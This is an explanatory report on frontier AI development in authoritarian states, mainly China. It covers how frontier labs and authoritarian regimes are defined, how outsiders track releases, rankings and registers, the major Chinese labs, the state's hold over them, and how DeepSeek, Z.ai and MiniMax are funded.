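# Frontier AI Development in Authoritarian States: the Labs, Their Funding and How Outsiders Track Them

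## What counts as a frontier lab and which states are meant

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models itself, rather than adapting or hosting other organisations' models. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the United States and China are far ahead of every other country. China is the only authoritarian state whose labs are only months behind the leading American ones. Russia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also build or finance large models, with weaker results so far. None of these governments publishes a full account of what its labs have, so outsiders infer it from the models themselves and from indirect evidence such as company accounts and trade statistics.

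"Frontier" and "authoritarian" are both looser words than they sound, and the list of labs changes with how an analyst pins them down.

### What training a large model takes

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Training starts with random values and adjusts them over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) until the predictions are good. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software or people grade the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

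The arithmetic runs on thousands of specialised chips wired together, each with fast stacked memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) to supply it with numbers. Labs also need data, which includes text, code and, increasingly, material written by other models. They need researchers who can keep a run on ten thousand chips from going wrong in its third week, and such researchers are scarce. Labs can buy most of this unless a government has banned the sale. An analysis of California's AI bill, SB 53, prepared for the state legislature, describes top companies as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

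Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual measure of scale. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP, an amount of computation, is often confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed.

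A standard approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the correction takes about four more. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the same figure as the European Commission's yardstick for a model of that size trained on a large dataset.

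Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP and nine or ten months to reach 10^26.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. This lets analysts add up a mixed stock of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but it overstates the performance of some because it leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality. Two clusters with the same H100e total can therefore take very different times to train the same model.

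How much an outsider can learn about a finished model depends heavily on how its developer releases it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. An analyst can count the parameters and test the model in private for as long as they like, but the parameters do not reveal the training data or how much computing power the developer used for training. A closed model is available only through the developer's own service, where the developer can change, limit or withdraw it.

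### Where to draw the line

Legislators have mostly defined the frontier by training compute, measured in FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class "with systemic risk". It does not use the word "frontier", but its aim is close. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the number as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies then made. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold when the state of the art requires it. The threshold matters more since 2 August 2026, when, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission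 gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

California set its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" and have heavier duties.

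Another approach is to classify labs by results rather than inputs. A model's capability lag is the number of months between its release and the release of the first leading model that scored at least as high. If a model released in June matches what the best American model scored in February, the lag is four months. A lab counts as frontier if its models' lag stays under some limit, say six months or a year.

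An analyst can also define frontier labs as those at the top of a ranking. Epoch AI, for example, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Rankings are easy to read but awkward to use as a definition, because someone has to decide whether the top five or the top twenty count, and whether three versions of one company's model take up three places. A lab can also drop from tenth to fifteenth while its models are improving.

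Whether DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, counted as a frontier lab in January 2025 depends on the definition used. By its own figures, training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. In January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the price, and OpenAI had first previewed o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek therefore qualified under a six-month lag limit, though it was well below both compute thresholds.

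Z.ai, a Beijing lab, is closer to the borderline. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, matching the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Z.ai easily qualifies as a frontier lab if the limit is a one-year lag. A six-month limit would probably exclude it on cyber skills but might not on another test, because in May Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months. Z.ai ranks first if only open-weight models are compared.

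Alibaba's online shopping revenue is many times California's $500 million threshold, but that revenue doesn't measure its AI models. Whether Alibaba is a large frontier developer under California's definition therefore depends on whether any of its models has passed 10^26 operations, which outsiders can only estimate.

Fixed compute thresholds miss efficient models, a complaint that surfaced within weeks of R1's release. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the European threshold. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which cuts the operations needed. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on abilities that somebody else paid to develop. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of skill for a modest increase in total compute. Fixed thresholds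 can also capture mediocre models, because a lab with plenty of chips and poor data can use 10^25 FLOP to train one and land in the same legal class as the leaders.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which the largest American data centres now exceed, reaches 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A threshold that only a handful of companies met in 2024 soon covers more, but the EU's was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026. California requires its Department of Technology to assess the definitions every year, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027.

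The department must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify a definition. For an outside analyst, this is the main consideration. Anyone can test a released model, but often only its developer knows what went into it. Shortly before the EU rules took effect in August 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that, even at the much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. In this report, "frontier" therefore refers to measured capability at a stated date, and training compute is evidence of how a lab reached that capability. A weakness of this definition is that how far a lab appears to lag depends on which test the analyst picks.

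### Which states count as authoritarian

The most detailed public classification comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that pools the judgements of more than 4,200 country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem data to sort countries into two kinds of democracy and two kinds of autocracy. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but those freedoms, or the fairness of the vote, fall short of what a democracy needs. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

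Freedom House, an American non-profit, awards up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties, and uses the two scores to rate each country or territory Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The table shows the classes from the V-Dem data beside the current scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

| State | Nord and colleagues: class in 2025 | Freedom House: score out of 100 |
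|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy, possibly closed | 10, Not Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free |

For the top five rows the choice of index hardly matters. For Singapore and India it decides the answer.

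Singapore holds real elections, but the same party has won them all since 1959. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) describes a legal framework that permits some pluralism but holds back the opposition and limits speech, assembly and association. Freedom House gives the country one point out of four for how its head of government came to office and three out of four for its safeguards against corruption, an unusual combination for an autocracy.

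India is the more contested case. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy, outside the "grey zone" they use for countries whose scores straddle a boundary. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the research arm of the Economist Group, gives India 6.96 out of 10 and ranks it 47th of 167 countries. That score makes it a "flawed democracy", a class that The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026) defines as scores from six to eight and in which EIU also puts Singapore. The disagreement is probably due partly to how the indices combine scores. Freedom House adds its scores together, so India's 31 of 40 points for political rights help make up for its 31 of 60 for civil liberties. V-Dem counts a country as a democracy only if both its elections and its liberties are adequate.

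V-Dem's cut-offs between classes also deserve some suspicion. In a commentary in the same report, four of its five principal investigators call them arbitrary and warn that countries in the same class may be quite dissimilar. Their warning fits Russia and Singapore, which share a V-Dem class but are 36 points apart in Freedom House's scores.

"Authoritarian" here means a state that V-Dem classifies as a closed or electoral autocracy and Freedom House rates Not Free. This definition excludes Singapore and India. Using V-Dem alone would add India's labs to the list.

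Dozens of states pass both tests, and this report covers five of them. China has the frontier labs, and most of the evidence is about China. Russia and Iran build models under sanctions that restrict their supply of chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and a route to American hardware, but few researchers of their own.

### What an outsider can see

Released models are the best evidence because analysts can test them without relying on the developer's claims. Chinese labs also often publish technical papers with parameter and token counts, which are enough to estimate training compute (roughly six times the parameters times the tokens). Listed companies file accounts, but these seldom separate spending on AI models from other spending. Job advertisements reveal smaller details. For example, a lab hiring engineers with experience of Huawei's chips is presumably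 using them or planning to.

Outsiders can also track hardware. Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, which limit how many chips can be running inside, but the images don't show who is using the chips. Customs records show goods crossing borders and are most informative when the two countries' figures differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, though this is inferred from trade statistics and nobody has counted the chips.

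Labs rarely disclose the make-up of their training data or their failed and experimental runs, which can use more computing than the final one. The full terms of a government's support for a lab are seldom public, and no index can list a model that a lab has trained and kept to itself. Remote access, the renting of chips in a data centre abroad, is especially hard to trace because the rental contract is private and the chips never enter the lab's country, so they do not appear in its customs records.

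## The Chinese labs and how to tell which are at the frontier

China publishes no list of frontier labs, so analysts compile one from the models that labs release, independent rankings of those models, and the government's register of generative AI services. The candidates are about a dozen companies and two state-backed institutes. In December 2026, perhaps five had a model near the frontier: Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, is harder to place because its newest model is deliberately small.

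### Releases and technical reports

Many Chinese labs release open weights with a detailed technical report, as Chan told a US House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026). According to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, the phone maker Xiaomi also published some of the tasks it used for reinforcement learning on its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model, which is rare for a model that large.

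Open weights also help to separate labs that train their own models from companies that adapt someone else's. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the layer sizes and vocabulary of the model it started from, so a close match with another developer's earlier release suggests that the model was adapted. Companies sometimes admit this themselves. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American coding start-up Cursor has said it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Composer 2 therefore doesn't make Cursor a frontier lab, even if the model scores well.

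Chinese labs often launch a model before outsiders have much evidence of how good it is. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 in a blog post that consisted mostly of its own test results. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and did so that day. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already scored the model by then, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Maier (2026) was therefore a little too strict in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which objected that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights were out. MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December as a closed model, but plans to publish the weights some weeks later, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

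Labs also tend to choose flattering comparisons. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government body that tests Chinese models, ran GLM-5.2 on its own unpublished software test, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

Besides missing unreleased models, an analyst who relies on releases may write off a lab that is between flagships. In late October, the commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese labs had released only light "Flash" models since late July. This is slightly overstated, since the release log beside DeepSeek's V3.2 announcement (DeepSeek, 2025) lists the general release of V4-Pro, a flagship, on 13 August 2026. DeepSeek had, however, already previewed V4 in April.

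### Independent rankings

Artificial Analysis combines many test results into one score, the Intelligence Index. In June, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Z.ai's model 51 points, ahead of MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (both 44) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (43). By 20 October, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model. Two weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which had already scored higher than Xiaomi's model. Three labs took the lead in under five months, so a lab's best result over the past year is a better guide to whether it is at the frontier than its rank in any one month.

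The tests behind the index also change. K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place with 55 points, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). On 27 October Artificial Analysis switched to a new version, in which tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight, up from 45%, and four long, complex agent tasks carry 55%. By 8 December the same model was 13th with 47 points, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). New American models account for much of the fall in rank, but the lower score comes from the new tests.

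According to the article's headline, every Chinese model has dropped out of the top ten. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all ten places, so MiniMax, whose M4 is 12th, is still the fourth or fifth best lab in the world on this index. A December ranking by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, was similar, and CAICT has no obvious reason to understate Chinese models. It tested more than 30 models and agents. Claude Fable 5.2 came first and M4 was the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to 每经网's *中国信通院全球大模型测试结果公布 MiniMax M4是前10中唯一的国产大模型* (2026).

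Arena instead has users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max entered its overall table in fifth place in early August, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By the week of 16–22 November it was 26th. That week Kimi K3 was 22nd and the newer K3.1 Pro 29th, although Artificial Analysis had scored K3.1 Pro 11 points higher. IT之家 warns that Arena reflects users' preferences and isn't a test of ability.

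Usage tables are an even weaker measure of capability, because developers send a lot of routine work to cheap models. In mid-November, Tencent's Hy4 was one of the two most used models in a weekly global ranking that 每经网 covered. Three weeks later, it was outside the top twenty on the Intelligence Index.

### The government's register

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They require companies that offer the public a service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, lists the services that have completed the process, with each one's name, company, province and date. The regulator counted 302 services at the end of 2024.

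The register is good for finding companies that an English-language search would miss, and for tracing a chatbot to the legal entity that runs it. It is nearly useless for ranking companies because entries contain no parameter counts or test scores, so the entry for a hospital's question-answering tool looks much like DeepSeek's. Provincial offices keep a separate list of applications that merely call another company's registered model, which filters out some of the companies that build on others' models. Some remain because a company can fine-tune an open-weight model and file the result as its own.

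The register can also omit the models an analyst would most want to find, because the measures don't apply to a model that its developer never offers to the public in mainland China. A lab could train the country's best model for internal use, or sell it only abroad, without appearing in the register.

It is therefore sensible to first collect names from the register and from releases, then remove labs that only adapt other labs' models, and then use the rankings to decide which of the rest are near the frontier. The table shows the result. Its rankings are from the Intelligence Index on 8 December 2026, as 虎嗅网 reports them for nine Chinese models.

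| Lab | Origin | Main model and date | Weights | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou, 2023; offshoot of a hedge fund | V4-Pro (August 2026); V4.1-Flash (September, updated October) | Open | V4.1-Flash outside top 20 |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing, 2023 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open since 4 November | 13th |
| Z.ai | Beijing, 2019; Tsinghua University | GLM-5.4 (December 2026) | Open for GLM-5.3 | 16th |
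| MiniMax | Shanghai, 2021 | M4 (December 2026) | Promised | 12th |
| StepFun | Shanghai, 2023 | Step 5 (2026) | Open for some earlier models | 17th |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud | Qwen4 Max (by November 2026) | Open for many smaller Qwen models | 15th |
| ByteDance | TikTok and Douyin | Seed series, used in the Doubao app | Mostly closed | Not among the nine |
| Tencent | WeChat and games | Hy4 (by early November 2026) | Open for some earlier models | Outside top 20 |
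| Baidu | Search | Ernie series | Open for Ernie 4.5 (2025) | Not among the nine |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and chips | Pangu series | Open for some models | Not among the nine |
| Xiaomi | Phones and cars | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (by October 2026) | Open | Outside top 20 |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat-2.0 (by July 2026) | Open for earlier LongCat models | Not among the nine |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute, 2020 | InternLM and InternVL series | Open | Not among the nine |
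| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed institute, 2018 | Emu series | Open | Not among the nine |

The ninth model is Ling 3.2 Flash, from Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, which is also outside the top twenty.

### The start-ups

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that has used machine learning to choose its trades. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and helped start the fund. High-Flyer had assembled a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its trading work before Washington restricted their sale in 2022. It set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 and paid for its research, so DeepSeek began with hardware and engineers already in place and no outside investors to satisfy. DeepSeek has since raised outside money in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.

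DeepSeek's low place in the table is based on a small model, V4.1-Flash, so it mostly shows what the lab can do at low cost. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the newest Kimi and MiniMax models, and uses only 16 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek said the model beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several tests of coding and computer use, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), but the company chose those tests. A successor to V4-Pro would be a fairer test of the lab.

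Moonshot is the easiest lab to place. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that when the weights of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out, the model matched a score that the best closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. The lag is under two months if counted from the October launch. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which it released in July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active for each token. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of parts of the training to make the open weights less useful to attackers. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a comparable version without such safeguards scored 90.5%. Ranking labs by cyber skills alone would therefore place Moonshot too low.

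Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. The company released its first GLM language model in March 2021, well before ChatGPT, and was the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 2 December, and it scored 10 points higher than GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index.

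MiniMax has moved up fastest. MiniMax (2026) says its M4 model has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active for each token. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026) reports that the company says it made full use of Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba to train the model. StepFun, whose founders came largely from Microsoft, gets much less attention abroad than its rank justifies.

### The platform companies

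*Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) counts ten active frontier labs and divides them by how they reach users. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun have to find their own customers, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan can put a model into apps that hundreds of millions of people already use every day. The division matters for tracking because a platform company can succeed with AI without submitting a model to an outside test.

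ByteDance is the clearest example. Its Seedance 2.0 accounts for over 80% of China's AI-video market by daily computing use, and an estimate quoted by Huxiu (虎嗅网) implies that its Seed team has about seven times DeepSeek's computing power. Yet none of its models is among the nine in the Huxiu article. ByteDance still belongs on a list of frontier labs as a probable member, though outsiders can't determine its exact position.

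Alibaba is easier to follow because it has published many Qwen models, though it has kept some of the stronger ones closed. Xiaomi briefly led the open-weight models in October. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 matched American releases from February, according to Gordon. Meituan says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, which would make the model important evidence about Chinese hardware even if it is some way behind the frontier.

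Baidu and Huawei are on most older lists. Both can train large models, but neither has shown a frontier one lately. Baidu was the first large Chinese company to release a rival to ChatGPT, its Ernie chatbot, in March 2023, but it isn't among Tech Buzz China's ten, and neither company has a model among Huxiu's nine. Huawei matters more as the supplier of the chips that other labs train on.

### The state-backed institutes

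Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the InternLM language models and the InternVL models, which also handle images. It also runs OpenCompass, a testing system that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and researches AI safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from Shanghai's annual AI conference, describes the laboratory as training "frontier-scale" models, a term that refers to size. The laboratory isn't at the frontier by measured capability, and it probably matters more as a tester. Its position as a tester is awkward, though, because it develops models that compete with the ones it might judge. There is also little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' unreleased models.

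The Beijing Academy of AI was once closer to the frontier than it is now. Its Wu Dao 2.0, released in 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, was among the largest models announced by then, and some of the Tsinghua researchers who worked on it were also building Z.ai. The academy now concentrates on research and on models that combine text, images and video, while start-ups and platform companies have taken over the expensive training of general-purpose models.

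### Who left the race

The Chinese press used to speak of six "AI tigers", start-ups founded to compete with the American labs: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. The first four remain in that competition. Baichuan turned to healthcare, and Alibaba absorbed the model and infrastructure teams of 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded.

Money seems to be the main reason. In early 2025 Lee argued that only the largest companies could afford to keep training the biggest models. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots and general assistants still earn little inside China. Mid-tier start-ups had to pay for ever larger training runs while DeepSeek and Alibaba gave away models that were as good or better, so it was cheaper to build products on a free model. The shake-out was also visible at the conference, where exhibitors brought more than 100 models in 2025 but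 far fewer by July 2026.

### What hold the state has

Every public chatbot must be registered. Under the official 2024 testing standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refuses at least 95% of those it should not answer. The forbidden content includes crime, discrimination and anything that threatens the political system. Graylin and colleagues found that regulators still see AI safety mainly as information control, and that developers comply but complain of the burden. The rules restrict the public service more than the model weights, which users abroad can download and retrain.

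The Communist Party is also present inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to support that organisation's activities. Alibaba and Tencent have had party committees for years. Nearly every large Chinese firm has one, so finding one at a lab tells outsiders little about who decides what to train. There is more specific evidence of state involvement at ByteDance, where a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received a board seat with the stake.

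Government bodies are customers as well. Z.ai markets its models to governments that want to run them on their own hardware. In early 2025 Chinese local governments rushed to use DeepSeek for paperwork and public enquiries. This does not by itself establish a tie to the company, because an office can download DeepSeek's weights without the company's involvement.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it with controlled technology without a licence. The department said Zhipu's research was helping China's military modernisation, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The department added the Beijing Academy of AI in March 2025. Listing doesn't stop anyone from downloading GLM, and it hasn't stopped Z.ai from training models. Graylin and colleagues report that Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei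 chips. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

### Private firms or instruments of the state

Much evidence fits the view that the labs are private firms under heavy regulation. They compete hard, and Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Central and local governments want equity in start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership would hurt them there. Lab leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their weights, and they described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision. Chan points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of building artificial general intelligence, while policymakers mostly want AI in factories, hospitals and public offices.

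Those who regard the labs as instruments of the state can point to DeepSeek, which Graylin and colleagues describe as partly state-owned and as valued in the expectation that the state will underwrite it. They can also cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every organisation to support intelligence work, and the lack of an independent court to protect a lab that refused. In April 2026 Beijing also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots. Lab leaders' statements to foreign visitors are weak evidence about government pressure, since the leaders would have good reason not to mention it.

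There is strong evidence that the state has power over the labs, but little evidence that officials use it to choose what DeepSeek or Moonshot trains. "Private firm" is therefore the better description of how most of the start-ups and platform companies work from day to day, though it doesn't mean they could defy Beijing. The term doesn't fit the two institutes, which carry out state research policy.

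Export rules may soon provide a harder test of whether a lab is a private firm. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, though they accepted that Beijing could later use the same system to tighten control. If the rule takes effect and forces a lab to withhold weights it wants to publish, the case for calling that lab private will be much weaker.

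## Who pays for the Chinese labs

Until 2026, China's AI start-ups relied on money from their founders and modest rounds of venture capital, while the labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent drew on their parent companies' profits. The leading start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from private rounds and share sales in the first eight months of 2026. These figures are from the American research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Revenue from customers still covers only a small part of the industry's spending.

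### Where to find the money

Prospectuses and annual results are the most reliable records, because auditors check them and false statements carry legal penalties. They break down revenue by product and show what each product costs to deliver. Among the start-ups, only Z.ai and MiniMax publish them.

Every company in mainland China must also register its shareholders and capital, and data firms sell access to the records. The register is good evidence of who owns a lab but doesn't show what the owners paid. DeepSeek's registered capital is under 20 million yuan, although investors have reportedly put in several thousand times as much. The register also covers only mainland companies. As WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) explains, many start-ups were set up under a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. Venture investors hold their shares in that parent, which files nothing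 in China.

State investors can be hard to spot even in the Chinese records. Moonshot's Beijing company had 13 direct shareholders in August 2026, and none was a government body. WireScreen, which sells ownership data, traced each fund and partnership back to its own investors and found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The national pension fund had the most, at 7.4%. These percentages are calculated economic interests. A government body that owns a tenth of a fund that owns a tenth of a lab is counted as having 1% of the lab, but it usually has no say in how the lab is run.

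Press reports of private funding rounds appear first and deserve the least trust, because they often rely on people in the deal who gain from a high valuation. In May 2026 China Daily reported that the state's semiconductor fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside round, but the founder led it himself.

The capital spending of listed parent companies is well documented, but it mostly pays for data centres that also serve cloud customers, so outsiders can infer little from it about the cost of training models.

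### DeepSeek's three years without investors

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek from 2023 until the first half of 2026, is private and publishes no accounts. The lab's total cost for those years is therefore not public, and analysts had to estimate it from DeepSeek's chips and models.

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of that himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Nobody has published where Liang got the money, but High-Flyer's trading profits are the most likely source. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) puts the round at 51 billion yuan, with about 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and 0.98 billion from the state's National AI Industry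 Investment Fund.

The commercial investors reportedly accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. Their money went into a limited partnership, which appears in DeepSeek's register as a single shareholder. The general partner, a company that Liang owns 99% of, makes the partnership's decisions, and the other partners share the profits. The state fund stayed outside the partnership and kept its vote, although its stake was only 0.28%.

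Jiang's source gave the valuation as 400 billion yuan, while Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) later put it at around 330 billion. The state fund paid 0.98 billion yuan for 0.28%, which implies a valuation of about 350 billion.

### The October round and the November filing

The second round was twice as large. Press reports at the end of October put it at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion). The Information obtained details of the deal, and its *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave nearly the same figure. DeepSeek had not confirmed any amount by 20 November, when Yicai Global published *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The reported valuation, including the new money, was 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

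In November, registration records revealed the investors. Hangzhou Chengyan, a new partnership with 31 outside partners, had taken 17.265% of DeepSeek. Tencent and CATL each held 9.57% of the partnership, China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities 7.65% each, and the venture firm Monolith 7.17%. The phone maker Vivo, the carmaker Geely and affiliates of Meituan were also partners.

The filing doesn't give the amount raised, but an analyst can test the press figures against it. A 17.265% stake in a company worth 615.5 billion yuan is worth 106.3 billion. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion for its 9.57% of the partnership, which implies a total of 104.5 billion. Both results are within 1% of the reported 105.5 billion. This confirms only that the figures are consistent with each other, because the percentages would be the same if every reported sum were twice the true amount. Tencent is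 a listed company, so its accounts could show whether the reported amounts are right.

State capital reportedly supplied 27% of the round. That is plausible, since China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, a vehicle linked to China Life and two linked to the investment bank CICC together hold about 25% of the partnership. The state's economic interest in DeepSeek is therefore around 5%, nearly all of it non-voting, and Liang kept control of the company through both rounds.

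DeepSeek also chose its investors, according to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). It vetted the names that funds submitted, gave investors little information and refused nearly every request to change the terms. One state investor did not invest because its own rules barred it from entering the partnership structure. This treatment of investors is hard to reconcile with the idea that state shareholders run the lab.

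DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer in September and has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, now also an investor, to prepare a Shanghai listing. Yicai reports a plan to file the prospectus at the end of 2026. The prospectus would give outsiders their first audited view of the lab's costs, and a listing would let staff sell shares they receive through stock options.

### Z.ai and MiniMax on the stock exchange

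Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about HK$4.3 billion. MiniMax listed a day later and raised about HK$4.8 billion. In July MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, more than three times the amount from its listing.

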